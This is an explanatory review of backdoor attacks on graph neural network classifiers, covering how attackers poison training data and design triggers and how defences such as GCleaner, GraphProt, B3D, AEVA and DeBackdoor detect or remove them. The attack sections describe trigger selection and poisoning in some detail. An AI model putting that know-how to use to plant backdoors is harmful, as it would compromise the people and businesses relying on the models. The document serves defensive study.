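# Black-box defences against backdoored graph models supplied by third parties

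## Graph models and how a backdoor is planted in one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph consists of a set of nodes, the edges that join them, and a list of numbers describing each node. Typical uses are sorting molecules in drug discovery, flagging fraudulent transactions and recognising malware. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model during training. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever the graph contains a particular small pattern, called the trigger, and otherwise works normally.

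Backdoors are mainly a problem for the many people who use a model they did not train. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, point out that labelled graphs are scarce in many fields and training is expensive, so developers reuse models from unvetted third parties. *Defense-as-a-Service* (2024), the preprint of a defence now known as GraphProt, describes the commercial version, in which a business uses a third party's model to answer customers' queries and a customer who knows the trigger can steer the answers. Black-box defences are those the business can use when it can only send graphs to the model and read its outputs.

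### From a molecule to a single class

In a graph of a molecule, the atoms are nodes, the bonds are edges, and each node's features record properties such as the atom's element. A molecule with n atoms and d features per atom is represented by two tables. The n-by-n adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever a bond joins two atoms and a 0 elsewhere. The n-by-d feature matrix X has one row per atom. A graph classifier takes both tables and returns one class for the whole graph, such as "toxic" or "not toxic".

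A GNN gets there by message passing followed by pooling. In message passing, each node starts with its own features as its vector. In every round the network then replaces that vector with a new one, computed from the node's current vector and those of its neighbours. Yang, Li and Li (2024), in *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey of the field, write one round as

$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(W^{(l)} \cdot \phi\left(h_v^{(l)}, \{h_u^{(l)} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

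Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node v after l rounds and N(v) is the set of its neighbours. The function φ combines the vectors, for example by averaging them. W is a matrix of weights that training adjusts, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After one round a carbon atom's vector reflects the atoms bonded to it, after two rounds it also reflects atoms two bonds away, and after l rounds it reflects no atom more than l bonds away.

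Pooling, which Xi and colleagues call the readout, merges the node vectors into a single vector for the graph, typically by adding or averaging them. A final layer predicts the graph's class from that vector.

Two features of this design recur in the defence literature. First, a GNN accepts graphs of any size. The graph need not be connected, as Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2021) observe in *Backdoor Attacks to Graph Neural Networks*, so a model given half a molecule in three separate pieces will still return a class. Second, every node contributes to the pooled vector, so a few nodes with extreme values can outweigh many more ordinary ones. An attacker who controls training can teach the model to produce extreme values for a pattern of the attacker's choosing.

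### What the attacker plants

Suppose a model correctly classifies a molecule of 16 atoms as toxic. An attacker wants the model to classify it as "not toxic", so that is the target class. The attacker attaches a trigger of five new nodes, which gives the model a graph of 21 nodes. If the model carries the matching backdoor, it classifies this graph as "not toxic". Without the five nodes, it classifies the molecule as "toxic" again.

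These sizes are close to those in published tests. The molecules in AIDS, a standard dataset of 2,000 compounds, average 15.69 nodes, and *GraphProt* (Yang, Lai and colleagues) tests its defence mostly against five-node triggers. *Motif-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a similar example, in which a drug-screening system lets a poisonous compound through as benign. In fraud detection, the target class would be "genuine user" or "licit transaction".

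A service that accepts graphs will classify any graph it receives, including the 21-node molecule, whether or not anyone could synthesise it. If the service instead builds the graph from a raw file, the attacker can only use graphs that a valid file could produce. Xi and colleagues found that their attack worked about as well under that restriction.

The attacker has two aims, and Xi and colleagues state them as a pair of equations. Write f for the backdoored model, f₀ for the model as it would have been without tampering, G for any ordinary graph, G ⊕ Δ for the same graph with the trigger in it, and y* for the target class. Then

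$$f(G \oplus \Delta) = y^{*}, \qquad f(G) = f_0(G)$$

The first equation makes the attack work and the second keeps it hidden. Real attacks satisfy both only approximately.

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data. They insert the trigger into some of the training graphs and label those graphs with the target class, whatever their true class. The model learns to associate the trigger with the target class because the trigger predicts that label very well. An outsider may be able to do this by contributing poisoned examples to a data set that the trainer collects from the public. A dishonest supplier who runs the training can also change the training objective.

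A backdoor differs from the better-known adversarial example, an input altered until a clean model gets it wrong. An adversarial example exploits a weakness the model happens to have, and the attacker generally has to search for a new alteration for each input. A backdoor attacker builds the weakness in before the model ships. Zhang and colleagues stress that one trigger then works on every graph, though not all later attacks use a single trigger.

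Researchers score attacks and defences with two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered graphs that the model assigns to the target class. Zhang and colleagues sensibly count only graphs whose true class is different, since assigning the target class to a graph that belongs to it is a correct classification. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered graphs that the model classifies correctly. Zhang and colleagues use that name only for models without a backdoor and call the same measurement "backdoor accuracy" for backdoored models. A good attack has a high ASR, and a good defence lowers it. Both should leave clean accuracy unchanged.

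### Why a test on clean graphs misses it

Testing the model on clean graphs whose classes the buyer already knows is worthwhile because it catches bad models, but it does not catch backdoored ones. The attacker deliberately keeps the model's answers on clean graphs the same as those of a model without a backdoor (the second equation above), so no number of clean graphs can distinguish the two.

A clean test graph will rarely contain the trigger by accident, because attackers choose uncommon patterns. Zhang and colleagues want a trigger that is unique among the clean graphs, so that the model associates it more firmly with the target class. Attackers have many patterns to choose from. Counting relabelled copies separately, five nodes can be connected in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, since each of the ten pairs may or may not have an edge. If each node may also be any of ten elements, there are more than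 100 million possible patterns.

In practice a backdoor may slightly lower the model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues concede that a clean validation set would expose an attack that reduced accuracy a lot, but a small drop is nearly impossible for a buyer to detect. If a model's true accuracy is 90% and the test set has 1,000 graphs, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about one percentage point, so a drop of that size can't be reliably distinguished from sampling noise. The buyer also has no clean model to compare against, because the untampered twin f₀ is not for sale and may never have existed. Xi and colleagues note that an attacker can adjust the finished model until its accuracy matches the supplier's advertised figure, so that figure is a poor baseline too.

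### Three founding attacks

Most defences for graph classifiers are tested against a few early attacks, which differ mainly in where the trigger comes from. Zhang et al. and Xi et al. each present their attack as the first backdoor attack on GNNs, and a survey by Yang et al. calls both pioneering.

The subgraph backdoor attack (SBA) of Zhang and colleagues is the simplest. The attacker generates one random subgraph of a chosen size and density (the share of node pairs joined by an edge) and uses it as the trigger throughout. To insert it into a graph, the attacker picks as many nodes as the subgraph has and rewires the edges among them to match. The subgraph is random because one in which every node joins every other, though also distinctive, could be found by searching for dense clusters. Zhang and colleagues also tried generators that imitate natural networks, but those triggers worked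 less well. They suspect that the imitations look too much like parts of clean graphs for the model to tell them apart.

They also tested the attack with a new random subgraph of the same size and density for each graph, instead of a single fixed one, and it worked almost as well. They guess that this is because the random subgraphs resemble one another in structure. If so, the model has learned to respond to a range of similar shapes, and a defender should not assume that a slightly damaged trigger is harmless.

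In the graph trojaning attack (GTA), Xi and colleagues replace the single pattern with a trigger tailored to each graph. A second neural network, trained alongside the backdoored one, generates the trigger, which covers node features as well as edges. The attacker then substitutes it for a part of the graph that has the same number of nodes and needs the fewest edge changes. Xi and colleagues argue that a fixed trigger is less effective because it ignores differences between graphs, and that it leaves the same telltale pattern in every attacked graph. A defender who collects a hundred molecules attacked with GTA may find no subgraph that they all share.

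GTA also targets a different part of the model. The attacker trains the network so that the pooled vector of a triggered graph is close to those of target-class graphs, while the vectors of clean graphs stay near their original values. Because the backdoor depends little on the final layer, a buyer who replaces that layer and retrains on local data cannot assume that the backdoor is gone. Xi and colleagues designed the attack with such buyers in mind.

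Motif-Backdoor, an attack by Zheng and colleagues, uses motifs as triggers. Motifs are small subgraphs that recur in a kind of network far more often than chance would produce. Zheng and colleagues counted all eight motifs of three and four nodes in four data sets and tried each one as a trigger. In NCI1, a collection of small molecules, five of the eight never occur, and those five made more effective triggers than the other three. Among motifs already present in the data, those more common in the target class than elsewhere tended to do better, though this pattern was weaker. An attacker can therefore choose a trigger from simple counts, without training a generator, and they report that a 5% sample of the data gives much the same counts as the whole. They then use their own stand-in model to estimate which existing nodes matter to the classification, and place the motif on those nodes.

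The finding that rare motifs work best as triggers gives a defender some hope, because a filter might notice patterns that are unusual for their setting. GTA weakens that hope, because each of its triggers replaces the part of the graph most similar to it.

In their original form, all three attacks use in-graph triggers, which alter nodes the graph already has. The five nodes attached to the 16-atom molecule are an injected trigger, which adds nodes. GraphProt, by Yang and colleagues, treats the two types separately. An injected trigger of five nodes makes up 5 of 21 nodes, or 24% of the graph, and leaves the original molecule intact. An in-graph trigger of the same size alters 5 of 16 nodes, or 31%, leaving only 11 atoms unchanged.

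### Attack success without a backdoor

Even a model with no backdoor has an ASR above zero in published results, because any classifier makes mistakes and some of them land on the target class. The trigger adds to these mistakes. Its five nodes change the vectors of their neighbours and contribute to the pooled vector, so they can tip a borderline molecule into the target class even in a model that was never trained on the trigger.

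Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by putting the trigger in the training graphs only, in the test graphs only, in both, and in neither. On all three of their data sets, a clean model predicted the target class more often when the test graphs contained the trigger, though much less often than a backdoored model did. They attribute this to a general loss of accuracy. With two classes, every error on a graph from outside the target class counts as a successful attack. For their one data set with three classes, they point out that the target class had the most training examples, so the model tended to predict it in uncertain cases.

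Another reason GTA disturbs a clean model is that its triggers are optimised. Yang and colleagues observe that they behave partly like adversarial examples and remain somewhat effective on models that nobody has tampered with. A defence should therefore be judged against the ASR of a clean model under the same attack. A defence that reduces the ASR to that level has removed about as much as the backdoor contributed, and the remaining ASR reflects the ordinary fragility of graph classifiers.

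### The idea behind input-side defences

A business that cannot repair the model can still change the graphs it gives the model. Yang and colleagues base GraphProt on the observation that the trigger alone activates the backdoor, though it makes up only a small fraction of an attacked graph. A piece of the graph that contains little or none of the trigger should not activate the backdoor. An answer that depends on the trigger should therefore change when enough of the trigger is missing.

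The defender does not know which parts those are, but deleting nodes at random will often remove some of them. If the defender deletes five of the 21 nodes at random, the probability that all five trigger nodes survive is C(16,5)/C(21,5), or 4,368 in 20,349, which is about 21%. In the other 79% of cases, the trigger loses at least one node. However, the same deletion also removes, on average, nearly four of the molecule's own atoms.

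The idea works only if two things are true. First, the backdoor has to fail when its trigger is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues succeeded with varying random triggers, which is a reason to doubt that removing a single node will always be enough. Second, the rest of the graph has to carry enough evidence for the right answer with pieces missing, which Yang and colleagues state as an assumption. That assumption is demanding for small molecules. A compound may be toxic because of one small group of atoms, and if the deletion removes that group, a model without a backdoor will change its answer too.

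## What the buyer of a graph model can see, and which defences that rules out

Deleting parts of every incoming graph is an indirect defence against a backdoor. A business with the model's weights or training data could target the backdoor directly, as most published defences for graph models do. Whether a business can use those defences depends on how it gets its model.

### Who handles the model, and who sends the trigger

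For example, a company that screens molecules for toxicity may use a model that a trainer built from labelled molecules supplied by a laboratory or a public database. A host stores the model and either runs it or offers it for download. The company sends its customers' molecules to the model and passes on the answers. One firm may do several of these jobs. *Defense-as-a-Service* adds a separate defence provider, which the company hires because it lacks the resources to protect itself. The provider receives each customer's graph, queries the model and returns an answer that it considers safe.

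Besides poisoned public data and dishonest suppliers, a backdoor could come from one dishonest employee of an honest trainer, or from someone who gets hold of the finished model. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *No Matter What You Do*, allow for an attacker who uses a small data set to add a backdoor to a legitimate model. Such an attacker needs no part in the original training and could upload the altered copy. A checksum published by the trainer would expose this tampering, but not a backdoor that the trainer put in.

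Some backdoors are planted for legitimate reasons. Yang and colleagues' survey describes data owners who hide a secret subgraph in a data set as a watermark. A model trained on the data reacts to that subgraph, which lets the owner prove where the data went. The survey also describes users who plant a private trigger in the data they upload so that they can later check whether a provider really deleted it. A buyer who finds a backdoor therefore cannot assume it is malicious. It may still be a problem, because anyone who learns the watermark might be able to exploit it, and a supplier who relies on a watermark has a reason to forbid attempts to remove it.

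Someone has to submit the trigger once the model is in service. In the toxicity example, a customer does this by sending the 21-node graph. The customer need not have planted the backdoor, because knowledge of a trigger can be sold. A drawing of one subgraph is enough for the subgraph backdoor attack, but GTA tailors the trigger to each graph, so the customer needs the generator network or someone willing to run it. In fraud detection, the attacker may never contact the company, because the company builds its graph from transaction records, and a fraudster shapes that graph by opening accounts and moving money between them.

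### How much of this is known to happen

There is little evidence of an actual trade in graph classifiers. A survey by Yang and colleagues names Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud as companies to which owners of graph models outsource training, and Hugging Face and Model Zoo as sources of ready-made models. *GDetox*, by Sui, Zhang and colleagues, names the same two repositories as sources of pre-trained graph encoders, which turn a graph into a vector and leave the classification to the buyer. Neither paper identifies a particular graph model that a business has put into service. *GraphProt* names no supplier or customer either. Its scenario is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one, from how companies buy other kinds of machine learning.

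There also appears to be no public record of a backdoored graph model outside research. In the experiments behind these defences, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, usually in models trained on public benchmark data. The lack of reports is weak evidence that such backdoors are rare, because ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal them and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it. But nobody can say how common the problem is, or whether it has ever harmed a business.

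### What each level of access costs the supplier

Which defences a buyer can use depends mostly on what the supplier will share. The table lists six levels of access, roughly from least to most revealing.

| Access | What the buyer gets | What the supplier gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | The predicted class, such as "toxic" | Least, though many answers together can train a copy |
| Probabilities | A score for each class, such as 0.93 and 0.07 | More information per answer, so copying should take fewer queries |
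| Embeddings | The pooled vector for each graph | The model's internal representation, on which a buyer can build other classifiers |
| Weights | The complete model file | The product itself, with only a contract to stop copying |
| Weights with clean data | The model file and some trustworthy labelled graphs | No more than the weights, if the buyer finds the graphs |
| Training data | The graphs and labels behind the model | Possibly confidential records, and the means to train a rival |

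Even the first level leaks information about the model. Yang and colleagues' survey describes model-stealing attacks, in which a customer sends carefully chosen inputs, records the replies and trains a substitute on them. The substitute can be about as accurate as the original, and the customer can use it without paying for queries.

A supplier worried about this would rather return only a class, because it carries less information than a probability or an embedding. With two classes, a hard label carries at most one bit. A probability given to four decimal places has 10,001 possible values, so it can carry up to 13.3 bits. An embedding of 64 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, can carry up to 2,048 bits. These are upper limits, and much of an embedding will be redundant, but the gap is large.

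The levels are not strictly ordered. Someone can hold the training data without seeing the model, and a download from a public repository normally includes the weights but may not include the training data. A business that downloaded its model is therefore not a black-box buyer, even if it has never looked inside the file, and it can use any defence that needs only the weights and a little data of its own.

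Researchers sometimes use the term "black-box" loosely. The GraphProt paper counts the outputs of hidden layers as internal information, so a black-box defender cannot use embeddings. Yet it says that an earlier paper, *Black-box graph backdoor defense*, with which it shares three authors, uses details of the model's structure for fine-tuning. A buyer should check what a method takes as input rather than rely on the label.

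### Repairing a model from its weights

The simplest repair is fine-tuning, or training the supplied model a little further on clean graphs. In their survey, Yang and colleagues say that this may easily damage a backdoor. But it is not a reliable defence, since Xi and colleagues designed their GTA attack to work even when the buyer retrains part of the model. The survey also describes a "dormant" backdoor that fine-tuning would activate. The attacker would tie the trigger to an internal representation, then remove the part of the output layer that maps that representation to the target class. The model would look harmless until the buyer's fine-tuning restored the missing part. The survey lists this attack only as a direction for future research.

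Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed fine-pruning in 2018 for neural networks in general. It removes neurons that stay nearly inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the network. Their theory was that a backdoor uses this spare capacity. The defender needs clean inputs to find these neurons and access to the weights to remove them.

GCleaner, the method of Zhang and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the trigger and then make the model unlearn it. It relies on a side effect of backdoor training: the model's internal vectors for graphs with the trigger are all similar. The researchers measured the similarity between vectors for different graphs on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The trigger raised the similarity from 0.498 to 0.874 in a model with the subgraph backdoor, but only from 0.372 to 0.415 in a clean model.

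GCleaner first runs GNNExplainer, which estimates which parts of a graph matter most to a prediction, to help find a stand-in for the unknown trigger. It replaces the least important nodes of each clean graph with a small generated subgraph, then adjusts the generator until the altered graphs all produce nearly the same vector. A subgraph that can override the important parts of many graphs probably triggers the backdoor.

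The forgetting step uses two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, gets some fine-tuning on clean graphs and then stays fixed. Training changes the other copy so as to minimise

$$\lVert F(G') - F(G) \rVert^2 + \lVert F(G) - F_T(G) \rVert^2$$

where F gives the class scores of the copy under repair, F_T gives those of the teacher, G is a clean graph and G′ is the same graph with the reconstructed trigger. The first term penalises the model for reacting to the trigger. The second keeps its answers on clean graphs close to the teacher's. A further term compares which nodes the model relies on with and without the trigger.

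In the reported results, GCleaner cut GTA's success rate on the AIDS molecules from 99.0% to 2.0%, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 94.6%. Across four attacks and four data sets, the attack success rate after the repair was never above 7%. The repair worked less well when the researchers put the reconstructed trigger on random nodes of the AIDS molecules instead of the unimportant ones, and between 15% and 31% of attacks still succeeded.

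In these tests, GCleaner had access to 3% of the clean data, which for AIDS is at most 60 molecules. Few businesses would find that hard to supply. The obstacle is access to the model's weights, which GCleaner changes directly. GNNExplainer needs the weights too, because it calculates how a small change to each part of the graph would alter the output. It is called "model-agnostic" because it suits any GNN design, but a query interface alone is not enough to run it.

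GDetox is a similar defence for encoders. Sui and colleagues assume the buyer has the encoder and a small amount of data for the task at hand, but not the pre-training data. Their method strengthens a teacher copy of the encoder, then trains the suspect encoder to match the teacher's hidden layers and final vectors, without labels. They report an attack success rate of about 4% afterwards, with a performance loss of at most 2%. A buyer who can only request embeddings could not use this method, because it requires retraining the encoder.

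### Finding the poison in the training data

Another group of defences looks for poisoned examples in the data. *XGBD* (Guan, Du and Liu, 2023) starts from the observation that image models learn backdoored examples faster than ordinary ones. The loss, a measure of how wrong the model is on an example, so drops sooner for the poisoned images.

Selecting the training examples with the lowest loss works badly on graphs. Guan and colleagues poisoned 10% of the AIDS training graphs, trained a model for one pass through the data and selected the 10% of graphs with the lowest loss. Only 28.57% of the selected graphs were poisoned. Their method, XGBD, widens the gap in loss between poisoned and clean graphs. It trains a helper model and uses an explanation tool to find the small subgraph behind each prediction. It then adds the subgraph's immediate neighbours and runs the helper on that piece alone.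 If the helper still predicts the training label with little loss, XGBD flags the graph. The reasoning is that a trigger can be enough to produce a prediction, while a clean graph usually needs more of its structure.

Downer, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training*, found that the explanatory subgraphs often missed part of the trigger or mixed it with ordinary nodes. Their method combines seven measurements, including how confident the model is when it is given only the explanatory subgraph, how closely connected that subgraph is, and how quickly GNNExplainer converges on it. The defender takes the same measurements on a set of clean graphs to learn the normal range for each. A training graph is suspicious if enough of its measurements fall outside those ranges, and the researchers suggest a threshold of two as a starting point.

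With that setting, the average F1 score was between 0.71 and 0.80 for each of six attacks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most of the poisoned graphs without flagging many clean ones. In the same tests, XGBD scored 0.61 against random subgraph triggers and 0.19 against motifs. Downer and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, and could not test GTA because of problems with its source code.

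A black-box buyer could compute only one of the seven measurements, the variation in how many edges each node has. The other six depend on GNNExplainer. GraphProt's experiments call the seven-measurement method GNNSecurer and report an attack success rate for it. That is odd for a tool designed to flag training graphs, and the main text of the GraphProt paper does not explain how the researchers adapted it to defend against incoming graphs.

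*DShield*, by Yu, Ma and colleagues, cleans the data and then trains a new model, mainly for classifying single nodes within one large graph. They compare a model trained without labels, which false labels therefore cannot mislead, with one trained in the normal way. This exposes nodes whose content doesn't fit their label and nodes where the normally trained model puts too much weight on a few features. On Cora, a standard benchmark for this task, they report that the ASR fell to 1.33%, against 54.47% for the next best defence. They also adapted DShield to whole graphs and tested it on three data sets.

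A2GBD (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent method for node classification, intended to work against any type of trigger. Du and colleagues point out that RIGBD, which looks for nodes whose predictions change when edges are dropped, fails against triggers hidden in node features. A2GBD ranks the nodes of the training graph by how suspicious they are and learns a sequence of repairs, such as cutting an edge or blending a node's features with those of its neighbours. The defender then trains on the repaired graph. Du and colleagues say that the repair policy needs no clean graphs, but the ranking step uses a model first trained on a clean graph, so the defender would still need one.

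These four methods are meant for buyers of data, and none fits the case where the supplier of a model is the attacker. Guan and colleagues state that their attacker poisons the data but does not train the model. A dishonest supplier can provide clean data with a backdoored model, and inspecting the data will not reveal the backdoor. The business could avoid the problem by training a new model on the cleaned data, but then it would not need the one it bought.

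| Defence | Access it needs | What a black-box buyer lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on limited clean data | Weights with clean data | The weights |
| Fine-pruning | Weights with clean data | The weights and the activity of individual neurons |
| GCleaner | Weights with clean data | The weights, which GNNExplainer also needs |
| GDetox | Encoder weights and some data for the task | The encoder's weights |
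| XGBD | Training data | The training graphs and labels |
| Downer and colleagues (GNNSecurer) | Training data, clean graphs and a model open to GNNExplainer | The training graphs and the model's internals |
| DShield | Training data | The training graphs and labels |
| A2GBD | Training data and a clean graph | The training graph |
| GraphProt | Hard labels | Nothing |

### A defender with nothing but the incoming graph

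GraphProt is designed for the first level of access. Yang and colleagues assume a strong attacker who controls the training process, knows the model fully, and has the whole training set and additional data. The defender has the incoming graph and a limited number of queries, five per graph in the main tests, and uses only the predicted classes. This is a sensible test because any buyer can use a method that works under these conditions, including one with more access.

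The argument that defenders really face such conditions is weaker. Yang and colleagues say defenders are "commonly prohibited" from using the model's details or fine-tuning it with auxiliary data, to protect the owner's privacy and intellectual property and prevent model stealing. They cite no contract or policy that imposes such a ban.

In the preprint, *Defense-as-a-Service*, the business owns the model, and the ban on access to the weights applies to the defence provider it hires. The business may well not want an outside firm to have its weights, but that is its own choice and doesn't stop it from using them itself. If it paid for training and received the finished model, it could run GCleaner in-house or let the provider run it under a confidentiality agreement. The published version keeps the ban but no longer mentions a separate provider, which makes the restriction look more general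 than it is.

The ban on fine-tuning makes better sense for a company that pays to query a model whose weights the supplier keeps. However much data it has, the company cannot fine-tune the model unless the supplier offers this as a service, and it would then be relying on the supplier it suspects to make the repair.

A company that cannot fine-tune the model still sees its customers' graphs every day, and it can use them in several ways without the model's weights. It can measure the model's accuracy on graphs whose true class it knows. It can learn what ordinary molecules look like, so that an unusual group of nodes stands out. If the contract allows, it could also train its own model on the supplied model's answers. GraphProt is designed to work without such data, but a company that has some is free to use it.

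The safest graphs for the company to trust are those it collected before it started using the model, since nobody had a reason to send a trigger to a model that was not yet answering queries. Later graphs may include attacks. The company also needs true labels, and it cannot use the model's own answers to check the model. Someone has to test the compound in a laboratory or wait to see whether a transaction turns out to be fraudulent.

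Researchers disagree about whether it is fair to assume that the buyer has a clean set. Guan and colleagues call an extra validation set "not always realistic", and Yu and colleagues object to the cost of making one. Zhang and colleagues assume a small set, and allow it to come from public data. Their view seems more convincing for the few dozen graphs that GCleaner needs, because a company that cannot establish the true class of 60 molecules also cannot tell whether the model it is paying for is any good.

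The assumption does hold for some businesses. A drug developer who submits an unpublished compound may insist that the screening company delete it after screening. A defence provider may have to accept the same terms, and would then have only the current graph to work with.

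## Testing a supplied model by queries before it is used

A company with some clean molecules of its own can test the supplied model before any customer uses it, and reject the model if the results point to a backdoor.

The simplest acceptance test is to send the model m clean molecules whose classes the company knows. A model with error rate ε classifies all m correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m, which falls to 5% when ε is about 3/m. So if every answer is correct, the error rate is below about 3/m with 95% confidence, or below 1% for 300 molecules. This bound holds only for molecules from the same source as the test set, so it does not cover molecules with a trigger.

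To find a backdoor, the company has to send graphs that might set it off. Researchers have worked out several ways of finding backdoors in image classifiers by querying them.

### Searching for the smallest trigger

In a typical image backdoor, the trigger is a small patch of pixels the attacker adds to a picture. *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector called B3D, which uses an idea from an earlier method, Neural Cleanse. In a backdoored model, a very small patch is enough to push any image into the target class, while other classes need a larger one. B3D looks for the smallest effective patch for each class and compares their sizes.

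A patch consists of a mask M, which is 1 for the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere, and a pattern P, which gives their colours. Stamping it on an image x produces x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·P. For each class c, B3D tries to minimise

$$F(M, P) = \sum_{x} \ell\big(c, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|M|$$

The first term is large when the model f gives class c a low probability. The second term grows with the number of pixels in the patch, and λ sets the balance between the two.

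A defender with the weights could calculate how to improve the patch. B3D estimates this from queries. It assigns each pixel a probability of belonging to the patch, draws 50 random masks from those probabilities and scores each one on a batch of images. The estimated gradient is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50} F(M_j, P)\cdot 2\,(M_j - q)$$

where M_j is the j-th mask and q is the list of current probabilities. B3D moves the probabilities against this gradient, so pixels that tend to appear in low-scoring masks become more likely. It then tries 50 random variations of the colours in the same way, and repeats both steps until the search settles.

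The score F depends on class probabilities, so a buyer who receives only hard labels cannot use B3D. The method also needs clean images, though a variant instead uses artificial images, which it adjusts until the model assigns some to each class.

Dong and colleagues tested B3D on 200 models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They had planted backdoors in 150 of them, and B3D classified 97.5% of all the models correctly as backdoored or clean. It scored 100% on traffic-sign models and 96% on models for a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Neural Cleanse, which needs the models' weights, scored 95%, 100% and 96% respectively.

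The number of queries is the main drawback. Each round tries 100 patches, and each patch needs a batch of images. Dong and colleagues give no total, but a search of 1,000 rounds with 32 images per batch would use 3.2 million queries for a single class.

A detector can succeed without finding the attacker's exact pattern, which should make the search easier. The patch that B3D recovers often looks different from the planted one or sits somewhere else in the image. Dong and colleagues moved one-pixel triggers around in five backdoored models and found that the triggers worked in many positions besides the original.

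### Working from labels alone

*AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) presents a detector for buyers who see only the predicted class. It alters an image until the predicted class changes, then measures how concentrated the alteration is. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to move an image into the target class is often to change a few pixels where the trigger would go, whereas in a clean model the change usually spreads over more of the image.

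When a model returns only a hard label, small changes to an image well inside its class reveal little because the label stays the same. AEVA therefore starts at the boundary between two classes. It blends an image with one from the suspected target class and adjusts the mix until the label is about to flip. It then adds small random changes to the blend and records which ones produce the target class. It reverses the sign of those that don't, then averages all the changes to estimate the direction towards the target class. AEVA uses these estimates to find a small change that puts the image in the target class, and records the largest share of that change that falls on any one pixel.

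AEVA needs more than one image because, in an experiment on CIFAR-10, about 47% of the peak values for a backdoored class fell within the range for clean classes. It therefore takes the highest peak over many images. With six images, the chance that all of them look normal falls to 0.47⁶, or about 1%, if the images are independent. AEVA adds up the highest peaks for each suspected target class and flags any class whose total is far from the others.

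Guo and colleagues used 40 images per class and 200 samples for each gradient estimate. With ten classes, one estimate for every pair of image and suspected target takes 720,000 queries, and the search needs more than one estimate per pair. They do not report the total number of queries.

Across three image data sets and four attacks, AEVA correctly identified between 86.7% and 100% of backdoored models. On CIFAR-10 it detected 91.7% of them and correctly classified 95.4% of clean models. But if 10 in every 1,000 models on the market had a backdoor, AEVA would detect about nine of them and wrongly flag about 46 clean ones. Only about one flagged model in six would be backdoored, so a flag would be a reason to investigate the supplier but poor grounds for accusing it.

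AEVA's accuracy fell to 48.3% when Guo and colleagues planted three triggers for the same target class, though adding up the five largest values instead of taking one peak raised it to 88.3%. AEVA also fails when the trigger is large, because the change is no longer concentrated in a few pixels.

### Learning from other backdoored models

A defender can also train a second classifier, called a meta-classifier, to recognise backdoored models. In MNTD, which Xu, Wang and colleagues published in 2021, the defender trains a large collection of clean and backdoored models and uses their outputs to train the meta-classifier to tell the two groups apart. The defender then applies the meta-classifier to the supplied model's outputs.

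Nearly all the work comes before the first query to the supplied model. The company would need enough data and expertise to train many toxicity models, and if it had those, it might not need to buy one. The approach also assumes that the practice backdoors resemble the real one. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) gives such a mismatch as the reason for MNTD's weaker results in the paper's comparison on the Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition with 2,000 clean and backdoored models.

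DeBackdoor needs no models other than the one being tested. The defender describes a family of possible triggers, such as "a patch up to this size", and the method searches the family for one that works on nearly every image. Popovic and colleagues search for such a trigger because they reason that any useful backdoor must have a high attack success rate (ASR).

The ASR is hard to search on because it moves in jumps. A slightly better trigger may not change the label of any image, and the search then gets no sign of progress. DeBackdoor replaces it with a smooth version:

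$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\,\delta(x)}}$$

b is the number of test images, δ(x) is the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and λ controls how closely the curve follows the true ASR. The search starts with a random trigger and makes one small change at a time. It keeps every improvement and occasionally accepts a worse trigger, though less often as the search goes on. This technique, simulated annealing, helps the search escape triggers that no single change can improve.

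Popovic and colleagues call their setting black-box, but the smooth score requires more than the predicted label. A buyer who sees only labels could use the plain ASR instead, but detection got markedly worse in the paper's tests as the smooth score came closer to it. Anyone reproducing the method will also find that the formula doesn't match the reported results. The paper defines the scores as probabilities and recommends λ = 0.6, which would cap the cASR at about 65%, yet it reports values above 99%. The software presumably uses the model's raw scores or a different scale.

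With the recommended 10,000 steps and 32 images, the search uses about 320,000 queries per class. These took about a minute or less on the researchers' own hardware, but would take almost nine hours through a remote service that answered ten queries a second.

Popovic and colleagues measured DeBackdoor's detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. On the challenge models it scored a perfect 1.0, except for patches on handwritten digits, where it scored 0.9. It also beat B3D, AEVA and all 39 competition entries. But the defender in these tests had a suitable family of triggers to search. For WaNet, an attack that warps the image, the search used the range of settings from the attack's original paper. Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software and accept that it may miss a new type of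 attack until someone adds a template for it. They also note that it may flag a harmless watermark.

| Method | Output it needs | What else the defender needs | Queries to the supplied model |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3D | Probabilities | Clean or artificial images | 100 trial patches per round, each on a batch of images |
| AEVA | Hard labels | 40 clean images per class | 200 per gradient estimate, with many estimates |
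| MNTD | Model outputs | Many clean and backdoored models for training | Few compared with a trigger search |
| DeBackdoor | Class scores | About 32 clean images and a family of triggers | About 320,000 per class |

### From pixels to atoms and bonds

Yang and colleagues' survey of graph backdoors lists statistical tests for triggers among the usual black-box defences. However, B3D, AEVA and DeBackdoor were tested only on image classifiers, and Popovic and colleagues leave graphs to future work. A buyer of a graph classifier would have to adapt these methods before using them.

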